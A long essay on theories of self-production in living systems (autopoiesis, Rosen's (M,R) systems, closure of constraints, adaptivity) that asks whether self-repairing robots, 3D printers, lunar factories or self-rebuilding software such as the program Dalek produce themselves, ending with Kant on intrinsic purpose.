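Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, turned the definition into a test. Whitaker (2001), in *Autopoiesis Checklist*, sets it out as six questions, which one asks in order until the answer is no. A living cell does well:

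| Step | Question | Answer for a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the system have an identifiable boundary? | Yes, one can trace where the cell stops and the fluid around it begins |
| 2 | Does it consist of components? | Yes, including proteins, fats, DNA and many small molecules |
| 3 | Does it work as it does because of how its components are related, and not just because of their separate properties? | Yes, the same molecules stirred together in a test tube would not act as a cell |
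| 4 | Do the components of the boundary form it by interacting with one another? | Yes, fat molecules in water line up side by side into a membrane |
| 5 | Does the system produce the components of its boundary? | Yes, the cell's enzymes make the fats |
| 6 | Does it produce all its other components, and do they all help to produce components? | Nearly, but it cannot make its mineral ions |

The last three steps matter most in ruling systems out. Some chemical reactions speed themselves up because their products catalyze them. *Autopoiesis and Cognition* excludes these reactions because they don't produce the container, such as a flask, that confines them. A drop of oil in water passes step 4 because its own molecules hold its surface together, but fails step 5 because it makes no oil.

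Step 5 allows a system to use materials from outside as long as it transforms or combines them itself, so a cell may take in sugar and turn it into fat. Production in a cell is also circular. *Autopoiesis and Cognition* describes how DNA helps to determine which proteins the cell makes, and how proteins help to make DNA, fats and small molecules. The small molecules affect how fast all these reactions go.

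The wording of step 6 is inconsistent. A system can pass with some components it does not produce, if they are necessary, permanent and help to produce others, but it fails if it has any component it does not produce. Ribosomes, the structures that assemble a cell's proteins, need magnesium, which no cell can make. Unless magnesium counts as a raw material instead of a component, cells pass only under that exception. The exception seems harmless for an ion, but would be much less so for a finished motor.

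### What Rosen meant by repair

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had arrived at a similar idea in the late 1950s, in a theory of metabolism-repair systems, or (M,R) systems. *Autopoietic and (M,R) systems* (Letelier, Marín and Mpodozis, 2003) explains it using the enzymes that process sugar. The enzyme hexokinase attaches a phosphate group to glucose and is unchanged by the reaction. A second enzyme rearranges the result, and so on through thousands of reactions. Rosen called all this activity metabolism.

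Enzymes do not last, so the cell needs something to keep replacing them. Rosen called this process "repair." But whatever replaces the enzymes will also wear out, and so will whatever replaces that, so an explanation that adds a new repairer each time never ends.

Rosen avoided the regress by arranging three maps in a loop. A map here is a rule that takes one thing and gives another:

- Metabolism, *f*, turns a set of materials *a* into products *b*, so *f*(*a*) = *b*.
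- Repair, Φ, uses the products to remake the metabolism, so Φ(*b*) = *f*.
- Replication, *β*, uses the metabolism to remake the repair system, so *β*(*f*) = Φ.

This does not yet explain what makes *β*. Rosen answered that, under certain conditions, the products *b* can themselves act as *β*.

For example, suppose a cell could have either of two metabolisms, *f* or *g*, and either of two sets of products, *b* or *c*. Suppose also that only two repair systems are possible. One makes *f* from *b* and *g* from *c*, and the other makes *g* from *b* and *f* from *c*. A cell that contains *b* and runs *f* must have the first repair system, so *b* and *f* together determine the repair system, Φ, and no further map is needed. If a third repair system could make *f* from either set of products, *b* and *f* would no longer determine Φ. Letelier and colleagues note that the condition Rosen needed is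 rarely met.

The mathematics shows that the loop can close without an outside maker. It doesn't explain how a cell assembles its repair system from molecules, which is harder than identifying the right system on paper.

Rosen's "repair" means remaking the machinery that does a cell's work. A healthy cell does this all the time, even when nothing has damaged it, so "remaking" would have been a clearer name. A robot that swaps a dead module for a charged one restores a part, but it would repair itself in Rosen's sense only if it made modules and whatever makes them.

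Rosen summed up the condition by saying that organisms are closed to efficient causation. An efficient cause is whatever does the making, such as an enzyme, not the material it works on. An organism must therefore make its own enzymes, though it can take in sugar from outside. Letelier and colleagues argue that every autopoietic system meets this condition, but that not every (M,R) system is autopoietic, because nothing in Rosen's maps produces a boundary. They suspect that the difference disappears in practice, since real molecules may be unable to form a closed system of this kind without also forming a boundary around it.

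### The dispute over computability

Rosen also claimed that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate an (M,R) system. If so, Letelier and colleagues reason, no computer can simulate an autopoietic system either. As evidence, they cite the computer model that Varela, Maturana and Uribe published with their test. Researchers who rebuilt it in 1997 found that the original depended on an undocumented rule. This is weak support, because one flawed program does not show that every program must fail.

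Palmer and colleagues (2016) describe A. H. Louie's attempt to prove Rosen's claim. Louie argued that an (M,R) system contains a set that can be defined only by referring to itself, which would prevent a Turing machine from computing it in a finite time. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) reached the opposite conclusion in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*. They wrote Rosen's loop in the lambda calculus, a formal language in which functions can act on other functions, and argued that programmers could use this expression to simulate (M,R) systems.

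The disagreement does not affect the biological idea that organisms make their own catalysts. Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, regard that idea as uncontroversial and say the dispute is about Rosen's logic and his claim about simulation. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, adds that the simulation claim is awkward for enactivists, who link mind to the activity of living bodies. Some enactivists rely on the claim, but it assumes that one can model a living system without regard to time or to what the system is made of, and enactivists cannot accept either assumption.

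In August 2026, Rubin, Roli and colleagues presented a narrower version in *Genealogies of organizational closure*. They accept that computers can simulate aspects of living things. They use "non-computable" to mean that no algorithm can fully describe how a system produces the conditions of its own existence. They present this as an interpretation, so it does not prove that no machine could ever produce itself. A simulated enzyme makes no fat, however good the simulation, and a physical machine could make its own parts even if no computer could model it completely.

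### Constraints that maintain one another

In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) object that Rosen's theory can make it hard to decide what counts as an efficient cause in a real cell, and that autopoietic theory does not explain exactly how its circular organisation closes. They replace efficient causes with constraints, which they define for a particular process and length of time.

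A structure *C* is a constraint on the process that turns *A* into *B*, over a time *τ*, if it meets two conditions:

1. The process goes differently under the influence of *C* than it would without it.
2. The features of *C* that make this difference are the same at the end of *τ* as at the start.

Blood vessels meet both conditions. They carry oxygen close to every cell, which diffusion alone would not do, and they keep their shape as they do so. Montévil and Mossio argue that the heart meets them too, even though it gives energy to the blood. In their account, the energy comes from chemicals in the muscle cells that each beat uses up. The constraint is the heart's structure, which directs this energy and survives the beat.

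The length of time matters because a constraint over one period may be a perishable product over another. Suppose a cell has 1,000 copies of an enzyme, and each copy carries out 100 reactions a second and lasts ten hours on average. An average copy then carries out 3.6 million reactions in its lifetime. It is a constraint during each reaction because the reaction leaves it unchanged. Over a day, however, nearly all the copies break down, and the cell has to make 100 new ones an hour to keep the number steady.

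One constraint depends on another if the second guides a process that produces the features the first needs. An enzyme depends on ribosomes in this sense, because ribosomes assemble it and are not used up in the process. It does not depend in this sense on an enzyme that only supplies it with material. Hexokinase, for example, prepares sugar for the next enzyme in the chain but does not build that enzyme. The water cycle does not qualify for the same reason, because rain, rivers, the sea and clouds only pass water on to the next stage.

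The dependence closes when constraints maintain one another. A simplified cell with one enzyme and a membrane shows how this can happen:

1. In a fraction of a second, the enzyme turns raw material into a fat molecule and comes out unchanged. It is a constraint on the production of fat.
2. Over several hours, the membrane loses fat molecules, and new ones take their place. The membrane therefore depends on the enzyme.
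3. In about a minute, the cell assembles a new copy of the enzyme from amino acids. The membrane barely changes in that time, but without it the amino acids would drift away. It is a constraint on the production of the enzyme.
4. Over several hours, old copies of the enzyme break down, and new ones replace them. The enzyme therefore depends on the membrane.

If the enzyme disappeared, the membrane would eventually fail, and if the membrane burst, the cell would soon run out of enzyme. The example leaves out the ribosomes, which in a real cell belong to the same loop because they contain proteins that other ribosomes made. If a researcher supplied the ribosomes in an experiment, the enzyme and the membrane would still maintain each other. That would fit Montévil and Mossio's account, which requires mutual dependence only among some of the constraints on a system. It would not meet Rosen's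 condition, because the ribosomes that make the enzyme would have come from outside.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) make the condition more precise. They stress that constraints act, decay and regenerate at different speeds, so a diagram of what produces what is not enough. If the cell with 1,000 enzymes made only 50 new copies an hour, their number would fall to about 500. That might be too few to maintain the membrane, and the cell would then die even though the diagram still showed a closed loop.

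### Why a candle flame falls short

A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the liquid up, and more heat turns it into vapour, which burns. Rising hot gas pulls in fresh air from below.

Over a few seconds, the wick meets both conditions for a constraint, because it guides wax to the flame and hardly changes. Over an hour, the flame burns the wick down without rebuilding it. The current of air is a better candidate for closure, since the flame both needs it and maintains it. But the current is only one pattern, and closure requires different constraints that maintain one another, as the enzyme and the membrane do.

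Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, say it remains controversial whether physical systems that organise themselves through a flow of energy, such as a flame, have some simpler form of self-determination. But they consider full closure outside biology highly unlikely.

### Adaptivity

According to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, a system is either autopoietic or not. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that this makes it hard to derive sense-making from autopoiesis. A well-fed bacterium and one that is about to starve both produce themselves, so by definition they are equally autopoietic. The definition separates conditions that destroy a bacterium from those that don't, but it provides no basis for saying that a living bacterium is doing badly. Yet a bacterium that swims towards sugar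 treats some survivable conditions as better than others.

Di Paolo therefore added a second requirement, adaptivity. An adaptive system can tell whether a change is moving it toward breakdown or away from it. If it is moving toward breakdown, it acts to reverse direction before it gets there.

Suppose a cell has 10 units of sugar, loses one a minute, and dies if it has fewer than 2. A cell without adaptivity carries on as before and reaches the limit after eight minutes. An adaptive cell might respond at 5 units, with three minutes to spare, by swimming elsewhere or switching to another food. The two cells produce themselves equally well for the first five minutes.

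Di Paolo's distinction between robustness and adaptivity is convincing, because only an adaptive cell treats a shortage differently from a surplus. A merely robust cell with a large store of sugar would survive a long shortage just by using up the store. A defender of the original theory could answer that Maturana and Varela already describe autopoietic systems as compensating for disturbances, but this cell compensates without regulating anything.

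Life-based theories that require adaptivity still require self-production. A phone that dims its screen when its battery runs low responds to a trend before reaching a limit, but it produces no part of itself.

The philosopher Mark Bickhard drew a related distinction between simple and recursive self-maintenance, which *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) applies to the candle. The flame's self-maintenance is simple because it sustains its own burning but has no other way of behaving if conditions get worse. A bacterium's is recursive because it can switch between swimming straight and tumbling into a new direction, depending on what it senses.

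For López-Díaz and Gershenson, autonomy means that a system regenerates its own constraints, and goal-directedness means that its activity tends to keep it viable. They hold that agency also requires the system to anticipate what may happen and adjust its interactions with its surroundings accordingly. A system could meet some of these conditions without the others, so passing a test for one does not show that it meets the rest.

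### Does a self-producing system need a physical boundary?

Maturana and Varela say yes. Without a boundary of its own making, they argue, the network is a unit only in an observer's description.

But a boundary does not have to be a separate wall. Sarti and Citti (2026), in *A heterogenetic theory of living systems*, describe a body as the region in which some quantity, such as a concentration, is above a threshold. The edge lies wherever the quantity equals the threshold, so the process that maintains the quantity also determines the edge, which does not have to be set in advance.

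Montévil and Mossio use closure, the mutual dependence among a system's parts, to mark the system's limits. A structure that takes part in this dependence belongs to the system even if it lies outside the skin. A spider rebuilds its web, and the web catches the food that keeps the spider alive, so the web might count as part of the spider's organisation. Anyone who finds that implausible has a reason to keep the physical boundary as the criterion.

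Hinrichs and colleagues describe a stranger case, dusty plasmas, which are electrically charged gases containing small solid grains. The grains repel one another, but the flow of charged particles around them can create attractions that hold them in spiral strings. The strings in turn channel the flow that holds them together. Plasmas also form edges without membranes, such as dust-free regions that opposing forces hold open. They consider this a real case of closure of constraints, though they do not claim that any of it is alive.

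That conclusion depends on a weak notion of closure. Hinrichs and colleagues acknowledge that Rosen's condition fails in the laboratory because outside equipment supplies the voltage and gas flow. Their own measure of closure compares how well a system's past predicts its future with how strongly outside events influence it. A system could score well on this measure without making any of its components. The plasma does not make its dust. It maintains an arrangement of grains, which is closer to a swarm holding its shape than to a cell making its membrane.

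### Does production have to be continuous?

*Autopoiesis and Cognition* defines an autopoietic system by its processes of production, so the organisation disappears if they stop. In *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos (2012) argue that such a system must also be unstable by nature. Its components keep changing and breaking down, and it lasts only because it replaces them. Montévil and Mossio contrast organisms, whose parts generally need the whole in order to last, with computers, whose parts stay intact when someone dismantles them.

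One can pause a simulation for a year and lose nothing, but the strings in a plasma disperse as soon as the power goes off. Hinrichs and colleagues treat this as the main difference between a physical system and a simulation.

Some living things can pause, though. Bacterial spores can lie dormant for years, and embryos can survive in a freezer with almost no chemical activity. A strict reading of autopoiesis implies that a frozen embryo is not alive until it thaws. Closure of constraints handles the case better because it refers to particular lengths of time. Cold slows the decay of the embryo's enzymes and membranes as well as their production, so they can last until production starts again. A computer's inability to make new parts when its old ones wear out therefore counts against the idea that it produces itself, but its ability to pause does not.

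The accounts also differ on whether a system has to make new parts. Rosen's condition requires it. Montévil and Mossio say that a worn constraint needs replacement or repair, and that either can create a dependence. Repair could therefore contribute to closure, provided that it restores the features that matter and that the repaired part helps to maintain whatever repaired it. Of the routes these theories allow, this is the most promising for a machine whose parts came from a factory.

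### Why reproduction is not required

Beer notes in *A Factory that Makes Itself* that lists of the features of life usually include reproduction. Maturana and Varela leave it out of their definition because a system has to exist before it can reproduce. Most neurons in an adult brain never divide, but they produce themselves by replacing their proteins and membranes for decades.

*Autopoiesis and Cognition* separates three processes that people tend to call reproduction. In replication, a system produces a series of similar things that differ from itself, as a car factory does. In copying, some procedure transfers the form of a model to another object, and this is still copying if the model itself carries out the procedure. In self-reproduction, a system produces another of its kind through the same activity by which it produces itself, as a dividing cell does. The 2005 tower of cubes built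 a second tower by copying, since it made no cubes for the second tower or for its own body.

Work from 2026 supports treating closure and reproduction separately. Sarti and Citti state them as different mathematical conditions. Closure holds when the process in a body gives back the same body with the same edge. Reproduction holds when the process completes a cycle that ends with two such bodies. Hinrichs and colleagues found that a population of computer programs copied themselves and passed on information to later copies, but had no physical closure. The plasmas they studied had the weak kind of closure, but nothing they could pass on as genes.

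Reproduction may still matter because it allows evolution. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues proposed in 2004 that life requires both a system that maintains itself and a lineage that can keep evolving. By that standard, a machine that made all its own parts but never reproduced would meet only the first requirement.

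## Does any self-repairing machine produce itself?

No robot assembled from factory-made parts yet makes all of those parts for itself. But robots do take over some of the work of repair, and they differ in how much. The table compares six of the systems described so far:

| System | What detects the damage? | Where do replacement parts come from? | Who or what makes the parts? | Who or what makes the repair machinery? | Does it fall apart without constant renewal? |
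|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, 2006 | Its program, from the tilt of its trunk | Nowhere; the leg stays broken | People and factories | People and factories | No |
| Modular robot of AIST modules | Neighbouring modules | Spares that researchers provide | People and factories | People and factories | No |
| Kilobot swarm that grows arms | Nothing; the robots follow their usual rules | Other robots in the swarm | People and factories | People and factories | No |
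| Brussels healing rubber, 2020 | The researchers who cut it | The rubber's own bonding groups | Chemists | Chemists | No |
| Truss Links | The operator, or a link with a low battery | Loose links that researchers leave nearby | People and factories | People and factories | No |
| Xenobot | Cells near the wound | Its own tissue | Its cells | Its cells | Yes, once its yolk runs out |

The robots do best at detecting damage, and some can also fit a new part. None of the systems without living cells makes its own parts or the machinery that repairs it. A xenobot's cells make both, but this may mean only that each cell produces itself, not that the xenobot as a whole does.

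The rubber is a less obvious "no" in the last column, because its crosslinks constantly open and close. But they stay in balance without added energy, so a piece left in a drawer stays whole. The rubber also reuses its bonding groups and never makes new ones.

### A robot that orders its own spare parts

A better robot might do more of the work itself. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes one in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025). He was replying to people such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who doubt that AI systems could be conscious, partly because such systems are not autopoietic. Schwitzgebel sees no reason for consciousness to require autopoiesis, but he argues that a robot could be autopoietic anyway.

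His imaginary robot runs on solar power and moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it collapses if the power fails. When it detects a fault, for example in its left leg, it orders a new part. It scans the delivery, rejects anything incompatible, releases the damaged part and installs the new one. It has three processors, so two can keep it running while it waits to replace the third. Sensors inside its plastic shell detect light through cracks, and the robot replaces the damaged pieces. If an autopoietic system must also repel intruders, people could send the robot fake parts that would ruin it, and it would have to detect them.

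Schwitzgebel sees no obstacle in principle to building this robot with standard tools, and he calls it minimally autopoietic. He also answers several objections.

The most obvious objection is that the robot has its parts delivered instead of making them. Schwitzgebel replies that people also need things their bodies can't make, such as vitamins and some amino acids, and sometimes order them online. The robot could even do a little manufacturing, such as assembling a leg that arrived in three pieces.

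Organisms also renew themselves continuously, whereas the robot repairs itself only after something breaks. Schwitzgebel doubts that this difference matters, but suggests that if it does, the robot could be put somewhere acidic, where its shell would constantly wear away. Fine tubes in the shell would then have to keep releasing fresh lacquer from a refillable bag.

Finally, a human body maintains itself at several levels, including its cells, its organs and the whole body, while the robot does so at only one. Schwitzgebel does not see why autopoiesis should need several levels. He adds that engineers could give the robot self-maintaining subsystems, or design a group of robots that recruits and expels members.

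The reply about levels is convincing. A bacterium has no organs and no smaller cells inside it, yet it is a standard example of autopoiesis. The reply about continuous renewal is largely right too, since replacement only has to keep up with decay. If a robot's bearings last ten years, replacing them every ten years should be enough.

The reply about deliveries is much weaker, and the argument depends on it. Schwitzgebel himself shows how broadly it could apply when he says one could even make a case for his desktop computer. The computer draws power, checks itself for errors, repels viruses and sometimes prompts its owner to have new hardware installed. By that reasoning, a car whose warning light prompts its owner to buy brake pads would help to produce itself, but Maturana and Varela use the car as an example of a machine that does not produce itself.

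### Does it matter that robot parts last?

One argument against saying that a self-repairing robot produces itself is that its parts last whether or not it is running. Shirt-Ediss (2016) contrasts machines with cells in *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, a thesis on how the first cells might have formed. A cell has to keep rebuilding most of its complex molecules, whereas a machine's structure stays in place. The machine's fuel moves that structure but does not become part of it.

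Schwitzgebel's electromagnets make the robot more fragile, but when the power fails, the modules drop to the floor intact, and someone could put them back together a year later. Theorists of life call a system precarious if its processes would break down without one another (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022, *The Problem of Meaning*). Only the arrangement of the robot's modules is precarious in this sense.

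Durable parts are still a poor reason to deny that something produces itself, because it matters more whether the thing made those parts than how long they last. Most of an old tree's trunk is dead wood, which can stay in place for centuries without renewal, but the tree made that wood from water and air.

### Why the material matters

The philosophers Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) explain in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems* that self-construction and behaviour are closely connected in the simplest living things. A bacterium moves using the same kinds of chemical change that build its body, so one can separate the two only in theory.

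In some larger organisms, a specialised system for sensing and moving has become partly independent of metabolism. It can work by its own principles, but metabolism still has to build and maintain it. A robot's control system is independent in its construction as well as its operation, because nothing in the robot builds it. A separate control system therefore doesn't rule out self-production, as long as the body makes it. Moreno and Etxeberria also ask whether people could build an organisation like the natural one, and whether agency might rest on different principles.

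As Schwitzgebel points out, Maturana and Varela's definition does not depend on what the components are made of, so it doesn't exclude steel or silicon, but in practice some materials make self-production much harder than others. An enzyme forms from amino acids dissolved in water, under the same conditions in which it later works. Making steel means melting it at around 1,500 °C, and making a processor takes a clean room full of equipment. A robot that made its own steel and processors would have to include a steelworks and a chip factory.

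Someone who wanted to build a self-producing machine might therefore do better with chemistry than with motors. *Is Metabolism Necessary?* similarly concludes that, under its strictest definition of metabolism, the kinds of robots people envisaged at the time would not be alive, but artificial life made from biochemicals could be.

### Are delivered parts like vitamins?

One can test Schwitzgebel's comparison by asking which working parts each system makes for itself. Vitamin B12 is probably the best example in his favor. Only certain microbes make this large, complicated molecule. The human body changes it slightly and uses it as a working part of two enzymes, so people depend on at least one component that comes from outside nearly finished.

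But the body makes the rest of both enzymes, thousands of other proteins, the ribosomes that assemble them, and its own muscles, nerves and skin. Schwitzgebel's robot makes none of the parts that move it, sense its surroundings or control it. A new leg arrives with a motor, gears and wiring already arranged to work together. A theory of self-production is supposed to explain how a system comes to have such an arrangement, and here a factory made it. If the leg arrives in three pieces, the robot makes only the two connections between them. Von Neumann's warning about parts that are already too capable applies to the pieces as well.

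Many bacteria need far less help than people do. Shirt-Ediss notes that a bacterium makes most of its components, including its largest molecules, from simple materials such as glucose and salts. Cell division is good evidence of this, because two daughter cells can both resemble their parent only if the parent has made a second copy of everything it could not take in from outside.

The comparison with vitamins does show that no sharp line separates raw materials from parts. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, met the same problem when they defined self-manufacturing as a machine making some or all of its own parts from raw materials. They distinguish this from self-assembly, in which a machine puts ready-made parts together into a copy of itself. They ask whether "raw" material could mean an etched circuit board, a plain copper-covered board, or only separate copper, glass and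 epoxy resin, and they answer by asking what a reasonable person would say.

A robot that wound its own motors from copper wire would produce more of itself than one that ordered finished motors, and less than one that also extracted the copper from ore. It makes more sense to ask how much of itself a machine produces than to look for the exact point where self-production begins.

### What share of its parts can a machine make?

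RepRap is a 3D printer designed to print many of its own parts. It melts plastic thread and lays it down in layers. Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath invented it, and the project gave the design away so that owners could make printers for other people. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 4,500 of the machines were made in two and a half years.

Estimates vary on how much of itself RepRap can print. Shirt-Ediss says the first version could print 50% of its plastic parts and none of its metal parts or electronics. The RepRap website gives 70% for a later version and says future versions will make their own circuitry, but not their chips.

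Such percentages depend heavily on which parts one counts. Suppose a printer has 100 parts, of which 60 are plastic brackets and gears, 30 are nuts and bolts, and ten are motors, heaters and electronics. If it can print all the plastic parts, it makes 60% of its parts. Leaving out the nuts and bolts, because they are minor and easy to buy, raises the figure to 60 out of 70, or 86%. Either way, the printer makes none of the ten parts that supply its heat, movement and control.

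The printed parts still help with the printing. Suppose one of the gears feeds plastic to the nozzle and one of the brackets holds the motor that turns the gear. The printer needs the bracket to print a spare gear, and the gear to print a spare bracket. If someone fitted each spare before the old part failed, the gear and the bracket would maintain each other, much as the enzyme and the membrane do in a simple cell. This would arguably give the printer a small amount of closure of constraints. It would still fail Rosen's stricter condition, because the motors and heaters that make the parts come from outside.

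The printer also needs a person to fit the spares. Jones and colleagues regard such dependence as normal, since almost every species relies on others. They planned RepRap as a partner for people, who would assemble new printers and get useful printed goods in return, as a bee gets nectar for pollinating a flower. This is a fair defence of the claim that RepRap reproduces with help, but a weaker argument that it produces itself, because the bee only carries pollen and the plant still builds its own leaves and roots.

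The partnership also worked less well than its designers had hoped. According to Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), hardly any owners print more printers, and mass-produced machines based on RepRap cost much less than home-made ones.

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study considered a far more ambitious machine, a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon (*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). Using only local materials, it would make various products and build duplicates of itself, which could then build more. It would be like a car factory that also made its own presses, robots and building. A factory this size could contain the furnaces and workshops that a walking robot lacks.

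The study uses the term "closure" for the ability to make everything one needs. To prove that a factory has closure, engineers would have to list every part, down to the screws, washers and springs, and show that the factory could make each one. The factory would also have to make them as fast as they wore out. The study's *Feasibility* section describes building a fully self-replicating factory as tremendously complicated and difficult.

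*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes to get there gradually. Its simple model starts with equipment that makes only some of its own parts and depends on human operators on Earth. The share of locally made parts then rises until the industry needs no more deliveries. In the model, this could take about 20 years and as little as 12 tonnes of cargo. In the smaller of two outcomes, the industry ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. If 12 of those 156 tonnes came from Earth, 92% of the mass would be local.

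An industry could make 99% of its own mass and still depend on imported chips, which weigh very little. It would stop working when its last imported controller failed. Full self-production requires the last 1%, which is why *Bootstrapping Space Industry* aims for complete closure. Both lunar factories exist only as plans. According to Jones and colleagues, as of 2011 nobody had built a machine that could copy itself from raw materials without help.

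### Software that rebuilds itself

A program can make a new component by writing text, so it doesn't need manufacturing equipment such as a furnace. *Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that embodiment should mean continually renegotiating what a body does, how it is designed and whether it holds together, rather than just having a body that moves about. By that definition, a program could, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking robot.

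*Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes a program that does some of this. The program, also called Dalek, consists of small components that exchange messages. It stores a description of its components and uses it in the two ways von Neumann proposed, as instructions to follow and as text to copy. A language model writes new components, and a compiler tests them before Dalek installs them.

In one test, Xie stopped the program and deleted the file that recorded one group of components. After a restart, Dalek compared its remaining components with the stored description and rebuilt the missing group. In another test, Xie removed the component that controls copying, and Dalek could no longer copy itself. Xie then supplied a specification of what the missing component had to do, but not its old code. The language model wrote a replacement that worked differently inside. The whole run took four minutes.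 Dalek used the new component to produce a copy, and that copy used it to produce another.

Dalek therefore partly meets a condition that the robots in the table fail, because some of the components it makes also make components. But it did not make its language model or its compiler, and an ordinary computer provides its processing, storage and network connections. People also decided what needed repair. Each test with a live language model ran only once, so the results show that such a repair is possible but not how often it succeeds.

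The program's boundary also differs from a cell membrane. Dalek records every change to its own components, but those components can read and write files on the computer without leaving a record.

Dalek also does not need to renew itself to last, since its files remain on the disk when someone switches it off. Kiverstein and colleagues raise a related objection to one of their own examples, a simulated bacterium that swims towards food but takes in no matter or energy to produce itself. The computer running Dalek uses energy, but none of it goes into making the computer's parts.

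One of Dalek's weaknesses has a close parallel in cells. A single component handles all requests to build or change other components. If it fails before Dalek has prepared a successor, the program cannot install a new one, because that request would have to go through the failed component. Similarly, a cell that lost all its ribosomes could not make new ones, because it needs ribosomes to make the proteins they contain.

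## Whose purpose does a machine serve when it restores its form?

Dalek restored the components listed in its stored description. If someone had edited the description beforehand, Dalek would presumably have built something different, and the repair would still have counted as a success. An injured animal does not seem to depend on anyone's description in this way.

Some philosophers conclude that machines never repair themselves for their own sake. Their argument rests on derived teleology, which is purpose that a thing has only because a designer or user gave it one:

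1. Repair needs a standard that determines what counts as damaged and what counts as restored.
2. In a robot, engineers set that standard.
3. In an organism, the standard follows from what keeps the organism going.
4. So only organisms repair themselves for their own sake.

The need for a standard is hard to dispute. When three bars in Wyder and colleagues' experiment rejoined as a star, the attempt counted as a failure only because the researchers wanted a triangle. The claims about where robots and organisms get their standards are more doubtful.

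### Kant's tree and watch

The argument goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790), which contrasts a tree with a watch. When people make something for a purpose, they start with an idea of the result. An owner builds a house because he has in mind the rent it will bring in, and the wheels of a watch fit together because a watchmaker had an idea of the whole.

Kant calls a tree "both cause and effect of itself" because it produces other trees of its kind and grows by converting what it absorbs into its own material. Its parts also keep one another alive, since the tree makes its leaves and dies if it repeatedly loses them. In a watch, by contrast, one wheel can move another but cannot produce it. Kant adds that a watch does not replace its missing parts or repair itself when it goes wrong. Some machines can now do both, but they still do not produce their own parts.

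Kant thought that people cannot make sense of organisms without the idea of purpose, but he treated the idea as a guide for studying them and did not conclude that organisms such as trees really have purposes. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, drop this restriction. Drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas, they argue that a system that produces itself really does have a purpose, which is to keep itself in existence, whereas an artefact always serves a purpose outside itself.

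Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms ≠ Machines*, calls these two kinds of purpose intrinsic and extrinsic. He denies that machines have intrinsic purposes, partly because an outside agent has to determine when their parts need repair. But in the 1990s, the AIST modules had already detected a dead neighbour and replaced it without help.

Nicholson's better reason is that machines such as thermostats and homing torpedoes regulate themselves, but their activity is not directed at their own preservation. The same is true of the AIST modules, which preserved a triangle their designers had chosen. He also accepts that a cell built from scratch by biologists would act on its own behalf if it then produced and maintained itself. He therefore excludes machines because of how they are organised, not because people made them.

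### Why pumping blood is the heart's function

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but people ordinarily count only the pumping as its function. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, explain the difference by how each effect helps to keep the body going. On their account, a part has a function if it meets three conditions. They leave artefacts for later work, but one can apply the conditions to a spare leg that Schwitzgebel's imaginary robot has ordered and fitted:

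| Condition | Human heart | Oxygen in the blood | Robot's spare leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps to maintain the system | Yes, by moving nutrients and waste | Yes | Yes, if walking takes the robot to sunlight |
| The system produces and maintains it | Yes | No, it comes from the air | No, a factory made it |
| The system produces distinct parts that help to maintain it in different ways | Yes | Yes | No, factories made the other parts too |

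The heart exists partly because it pumps. If it stopped, the body would die and could no longer maintain a heart. Pumping therefore also provides a standard for judging the heart. A heart that no longer pumps properly is defective because it fails the first condition while still meeting the other two. Mossio and colleagues call oxygen useful rather than functional, because the body needs it but does not make it.

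The spare leg may be just as useful to the robot, but the robot's earlier walking did not produce it. The leg exists because engineers wanted a robot that could walk, and a broken leg is defective by their standard. In later work, Mossio and Bich identify functions with constraints that maintain one another, as the enzyme and the membrane do in a simple cell. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* describes this approach as reinterpreting Kant's idea so that the causes at work in a living system make its purpose real.

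The account works best for parts that an organism cannot live without, but people can live without sight. Mossio and colleagues answer that an organism may have several ways of maintaining itself. Someone who goes blind changes to another way by finding new means of getting food and moving around. The eyes are defective by the standard of the earlier way, which other members of the species still follow. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the standard depend partly on a comparison with other ways of living, and not only on what keeps this person alive.

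Reproductive organs are harder to explain, since an animal can survive without them. Mossio and colleagues suggest that these organs help maintain a larger system made up of successive generations, though they admit that nobody has yet worked out a full theory of such systems. If they are right, even an organism may have parts that serve something other than itself, as a frog's ovaries serve its lineage.

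### When nobody draws the final shape

Engineers clearly set the standard for robot modules that carry a blueprint. This is less clear for the Kilobots that grew arms without a blueprint, since nobody chose where the arms would go. But Slavkov and colleagues wanted arms and chose numbers for the equations that would produce them, so they put their standard into the rule the robots followed.

The robots' rule does not distinguish a damaged swarm from a whole one. The swarm tends towards certain shapes, but only people treat a missing arm as damage. When two lost arms did not grow back, someone who wanted a cross would have called it a failed repair, although the robots may all have followed their instructions perfectly.

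Engineers use the training loss to set the form that a neural cellular automaton restores. If they had trained the rule on a butterfly instead of a lizard, it would repair butterflies. Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, even when they are only implicit in its data and training objectives.

The lizard did come from outside the program, but that doesn't settle whose goal it is now. By Nicholson's reasoning, a cell built in a laboratory could act for itself even though biologists had chosen its design. A stronger reason to deny that the lizard is the program's own goal is that nothing in the program depends on it, since the computer runs the rule equally well whether the lizard is whole or has a hole in it.

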